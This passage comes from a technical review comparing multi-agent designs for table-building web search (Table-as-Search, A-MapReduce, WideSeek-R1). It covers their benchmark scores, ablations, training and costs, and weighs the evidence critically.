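The table has key columns that name the candidates, constraint columns that record whether each candidate meets the conditions in the question, and information columns that hold the facts the user wants. For the question about low-cost airlines in Korea, the key would be the airline, a constraint might be that it was flying in June 2026, and the information columns would cover its parent company, launch year, hub and fleet. Constraint columns let the agents record checks on candidates that turn out not to qualify.

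A planning agent sets up the table and then repeats a cycle:

1. If there are too few valid candidates, it writes several different search strategies and sends each one to a sub-agent. The sub-agents add any candidates they find as new rows.
2. If there are enough candidates but some cells are empty, it sends sub-agents to the incomplete rows. Each one looks up the missing facts for its row and writes them into the table.
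3. It checks whether the table looks complete and either starts another round or exports the rows as the answer.

The planner can look up results in the database instead of keeping every search result in its context window. This reduces the risk of context overflow, which ended many DeepWideSearch runs.

With Claude Sonnet 4, this design helped more with entities than with attributes, even though the table shows empty cells but not missing rows. Entity recall rose from 64.0% with the ordinary multi-agent version to 72.4%, and entity precision rose from 78.4% to 84.6%. The approximate accuracy of cells in the found rows stayed at 81%, and the share of those rows that were completely right fell from 50% to 47%.

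The first step of the cycle likely explains this. Several sub-agents look for candidates by different routes, and a candidate stays in the table once added. An ordinary main agent may run fewer searches or drop some candidates when it writes the answer. The paper does not test these explanations separately, for example by keeping the table but allowing only one search strategy per round.

The design seems to help most with large tables. On the paper's subset of 50 WideSearch tasks, it beat the baseline by 13.3 points in the group with the largest tables and by 1.7 points in the group with the next largest. These groups are small, so a few unusual tables could account for much of the difference.

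On the paper's 20 business requests, which combine filtering merchants with looking up their details, the table-based design scored 55.9% on membership F1, compared with 51.2% for Google's Gemini Deep Research, 39.5% for a single agent and 39.3% for the multi-agent baseline. Ordinary splitting did not help find the merchants, but it raised the precision of the collected details from 35.2% to 44.2%. The table-based design reached 63.5% precision. The evidence is weaker than for WideSearch because there were few requests and the experts built the reference partly from candidates that the competing systems had found. Any merchant that all the systems missed would not count against any of them.

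### Strong planners and strong searchers

On the 50-task subset, giving the sub-agents a much smaller model, Qwen3-30B, caused far more errors in attributes than in entities. *Table-as-Search* also tests the reverse case, replacing the planner, Qwen3-Max, with Qwen3-30B and keeping the sub-agents fixed.

| Change | Membership F1 | Cell F1 | Row F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker planner | 58.1 → 33.3 | 48.0 → 22.9 | 25.5 → 8.6 |
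| Weaker sub-agents | 66.9 → 63.6 | 57.8 → 45.0 | 38.5 → 16.9 |

With a weak planner, the system misses both entities and attributes. The paper concludes that the planner is the critical part and that weaker sub-agents have a much milder effect. This is true for finding entities but doubtful for completing rows, since weaker sub-agents cut row F1 by 21.6 points and a weaker planner cut it by 16.9. However, the planner test started from a lower score, and its proportional loss was larger (66% against 56%).

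Specialised sub-agents had a similarly uneven effect, helping the system find more entities and facts but not complete more rows. When MiroThinker-8B, a small model trained for deep search, replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash in the sub-agents, membership F1 rose from 65.8% to 75.9% and cell F1 from 52.5% to 59.0%, but row F1 dropped slightly, from 32.7% to 32.1%.

### One list, many lookups

*A-MapReduce* more strictly separates finding the entities from filling in their attributes. It borrows its structure from MapReduce, a method of processing large data sets on many computers. The "map" step applies the same operation to many pieces of data in parallel, and the "reduce" step merges the results.

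A manager agent first searches for the full list of entities. It puts them in a grid with any information it already has about each, then writes a single question with blanks, such as "What is the minimum GPA for a master's in civil engineering at ___?" For the GPA task, filling in the blank from each row produces sixteen questions. The manager groups these into batches, and a separate search agent handles each batch. A program merges the answers, and if any cells are still empty, the manager sends out questions for only those cells.

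The batches can contain one row each, rows that share an attribute, or a grouping that the manager chooses. In one example, the task is to list the ten richest people according to Forbes for each year from 2019 to 2024, with several facts about each. One run used 60 agents, one for each row. Another grouped the rows by year and used six agents, since a page about one year's ranking covers ten rows. The second run was faster (32 minutes against 39), cost less ($1.20 against $1.56), and had a slightly higher cell F1 (79% against 76%).

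The list of rows is the weak point. The manager's instructions call for a few searches to confirm that the list is complete, but they also include the rule "Enumerate the rows from one source only". If that source leaves out Aero K, the search agents will look up only the other eight airlines. The final check will still pass because it compares the number of rows with the same list of eight.

Under the instructions, the agent must try other sources if a page is unavailable, and leave the cell blank if it still can't find the value. The benchmark doesn't score a blank cell higher than a guess, but the blank shows the user that the value is missing.

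*A-MapReduce* ran on GPT-5-mini, and its main baseline was Flash-Searcher, a system that identifies independent subtasks and runs them in parallel. On WideSearch, A-MapReduce raised cell F1 from 55.0% to 67.8% and row F1 from 34.4% to 45.2%, but part of this gain came from a memory that the baseline did not have.

After each benchmark task, the system stores how it divided the work and the result's score. On later tasks, it retrieves similar past cases, both good and bad, along with general hints drawn from them. The benchmark's own evaluator produces the scores by comparing the table with the reference. The agents never see the reference values, but they learn which ways of working scored well on this benchmark. Someone using the system on a new question would usually have no such scores to learn from.

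The version without memory is therefore the fairer comparison.

| System (GPT-5-mini) | Cell F1 | Row F1 | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smolagents | 51.3 | 23.0 | 2,618 |
| Flash-Searcher | 55.0 | 34.4 | 1,205 |
| *A-MapReduce* without memory | 64.6 | 41.6 | 1,461 |
| *A-MapReduce* with memory | 67.8 | 45.2 | 954 |

In a fairer comparison, without memory, the system kept most of its accuracy gain over Flash-Searcher, scoring 9.6 points higher on cell F1 and 7.2 higher on row F1, but it took about a fifth longer. Dividing the work by entity made the tables more accurate, and adding memory made the system faster than the baseline.

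Another test removed the grid and the question template. Cell F1 fell by only 2.2 points, but row F1 fell by 5.8 and the cost per task rose from $0.60 to $1.08. The agents may still have found most of the facts but left gaps in more rows. The grid specifies which entity each search agent is working on and which columns it has to return.

These scores don't show how many entities the system missed on WideSearch. On DeepWideSearch, it scored higher than Flash-Searcher on both membership F1 (51.8% vs. 42.1%) and row F1 (26.4% vs. 19.4%). Core entity accuracy was only 3.5 points higher, so most of the improvement came after the agents had worked out what the table was about. This comparison covers only the version with memory.

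### Training agents to divide the work

*WideSeek-R1* trains a model for the work by reinforcement learning, whereas the designs so far rely on instructions to existing models. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat the kinds of attempts that scored well. Training starts from Qwen3-4B, a small open model with four billion parameters. One copy of the model is the lead agent, and its only tool creates up to ten sub-agents at a time. The sub-agents are copies of the same model with tools for searching and reading pages.

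For each training question, the system makes several complete attempts. Attempt *i* receives a reward *R*ᵢ, based mainly on how well its table matches the reference. The training procedure then compares that reward with the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of the rewards for all attempts at the question:

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − *μ*) / *σ*

Suppose four attempts receive rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. Their mean is 0.4 and their standard deviation is 0.14, so the values of *A* are −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Training makes the model's choices in the last attempt more likely and those in the first less likely.

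Every agent in an attempt receives the same value of *A*. This keeps the procedure simple, but it sometimes penalizes the wrong agents. If the lead agent omits the Australian universities and its sub-agents fill in the American ones perfectly, they all receive the same low score. The procedure also averages over the agents in each attempt, so attempts with many sub-agents don't dominate training. Without this step, the lead agent tended to create more and more sub-agents without improving the answer.

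The training needed far more questions than any benchmark provides. A pipeline used Gemini 3 Pro to write requests for tables of 10 to 50 rows, based on an existing collection of questions about Wikipedia. Gemini answered each request twice, and the pipeline kept only requests whose two tables agreed closely, which produced 20,000 tasks. As in Ko-WideSearch, agreement can't reveal a row that both answers missed, and here both answers came from the same model. To save money, the agents searched an offline copy of Wikipedia from 2018 during training. The whole process still took about 3,000 hours of computing on H100 GPUs.

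The team also trained a single agent on the same data with the same tools, which makes it possible to separate the effect of training from the effect of splitting the task.

| Qwen3-4B on WideSearch | Cell F1 | Row F1 | Whole-table success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, no extra training | 20.1 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Single agent, trained | 28.1 | 6.5 | 0.3 |
| Multi-agent, no extra training | 31.2 | 8.4 | 0.0 |
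| Multi-agent, trained | 40.0 | 15.3 | 0.4 |

Splitting the task among multiple agents raised cell F1 by 11.1 points without training and by 11.9 with it. Training raised cell F1 by 8.0 points for the single agent and by 8.8 for the multi-agent system. The two effects are nearly independent on cell F1, but each raises row F1 more when combined with the other.

The team also tested the trained model in one role at a time. Training either the lead agent or the sub-agents improved cell F1 by similar amounts, but training the sub-agents, which read the pages, produced a larger gain on complete rows. This agrees with the finding in *Table-as-Search* that weaker sub-agents mostly damage the details.

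The paper describes the trained system as comparable to DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. That holds for cell F1, where the trained system scored 40.0% and DeepSeek-R1, run as a single agent, scored 41.3%. DeepSeek-R1 was clearly ahead on complete rows, at 20.7% against 15.3%. The DeepSeek-R1 scores come from Wong and colleagues, while the published guide to testing the trained system uses corrected reference tables and a different judge. If the paper also used these, the two systems were not tested in quite the same way.

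### Little change in perfect tables

All four designs improved partial scores by several points or more. The next table compares each design's whole-table success with that of a baseline on the same model. The last column estimates the number of perfect tables in 800 runs (four for each of the 200 tasks).

| Design and model | Baseline | Row F1 | Whole-table success (%) | Perfect tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
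| Parallel sub-agents, Claude Sonnet 4 (thinking) | Single agent | 31.7 → 38.5 | 2.3 → 3.6 | 18 → 29 |
| *Table-as-Search*, Claude Sonnet 4 (no thinking) | Parallel sub-agents | 33.7 → 36.7 | 3.2 → 3.5 | 26 → 28 |
| *A-MapReduce* with memory, GPT-5-mini | Flash-Searcher | 34.4 → 45.2 | 6.4 → 7.5 | 51 → 60 |
| *WideSeek-R1*, trained Qwen3-4B | Trained single agent | 6.5 → 15.3 | 0.3 → 0.4 | 2 → 3 |

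None of these increases is large enough on its own to rule out chance. The best evidence that splitting the task among sub-agents produces more perfect tables is the total across the seven models that Wong and colleagues tested. The models produced 107 perfect tables in 5,600 runs as single agents and 153 with sub-agents. The increase is probably real, but fewer than 3% of the runs with sub-agents produced a perfect table.

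*A-MapReduce* had a larger relative gain on DeepWideSearch, where whole-table success rose from 2.6% with Flash-Searcher to 4.4%, or from about 23 to 39 perfect tables in 880 runs. Its perfect tables came from 14 questions, compared with 10 for Flash-Searcher, so the result depends on a small number of tasks.

Most tables start far from perfect, so partial scores can rise without producing perfect tables. With the table-based planner, a user of Claude Sonnet 4 would have fewer rows to add, but a typical table would still fail.

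None of the four designs has a second agent check the collected facts by looking them up again. The agents divide the cells among themselves, so each cell usually depends on one agent's reading of one or two pages. If that agent takes a GPA from the wrong university, the merging step has no second value to compare it with. The repair round in *A-MapReduce* looks for blank cells, so it doesn't catch wrong figures.

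Wong and colleagues recommend multi-agent systems partly because agents could cross-check one another, as the human annotators did. In their own system, the main agent decides whether to arrange this. A direct test would compare two systems given the same number of tool calls. One would divide the table among more agents, and the other would have two agents fill each part independently and investigate where they disagree. The second system would probably find fewer entities, but it could produce more complete rows.

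### More searching and higher cost

The designs that did better than a single agent usually searched more, but Ko-WideSearch shows that more searching is not enough by itself. In Jeong's tests, the two systems that searched most averaged 66 and 57 tool calls per table and finished near the bottom, while GPT-5.5 averaged 33 and came first. Cost was somewhat more closely related to quality, at least between two of the leading systems. GPT-5.5 cost $0.87 per table and had a row F1 about nine points higher than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which cost $0.23.

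These comparisons are between different models, so they don't show what would happen if one model searched more. A weak model may make many calls because its earlier ones failed. The extra money spent on GPT-5.5 also pays for a different model as well as more computing. The figures can help someone choose between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but not decide whether to let DeepSeek-V4-Pro search for longer.

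*WideSeek-R1* comes closer to a test of effort because it varies the budget of a single model. When the untrained Qwen3-4B worked alone, more turns helped at first and then made almost no difference. Switching to parallel sub-agents raised its score further, but the score began to fall at ten sub-agents. The paper suggests that the lead agent could not handle so many conflicting reports. The trained version continued to improve up to ten, the largest number tested.

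Repeating the whole task is another way to use more compute, but even the best of 128 attempts by Kimi K2 rarely gave a perfect table. Better organisation can replace some of this repetition. On the 50-task subset in *Table-as-Search*, a single run of the table-based agent with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 199.7 correct cells per task. The ordinary multi-agent version averaged 158.0 in a single run and 199.4 when evaluators took the best of four. In a separate comparison using Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of two table-based runs beat the best of four ordinary ones, with a similar or smaller number of tool calls.

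In tests of *A-MapReduce* with the same model, removing the system's memory raised the cost per task from $0.60 to $1.05 and lowered cell F1 from 70.1% to 65.0%. The extra money went on repeated searches that the full version avoided by dividing the work better. These scores differ slightly from the main results, probably because the tests used a different set of tasks.

The choice of model may matter more than any of these designs. All four comparisons use models released in 2025. OpenRouter's cell F1 of 84.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol is well above the 67.8% that *A-MapReduce* achieved with GPT-5-mini, though ordinary agents on GPT-5.6 Luna scored far lower in the tests for *Web$hell*. A newer model may gain less from sub-agents if it already searches thoroughly, or more if it is better at dividing the work and checking their results. Testing GPT-5.6 Sol with and without sub-agents, on the same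 tasks and with the same number of tool calls, would show which.
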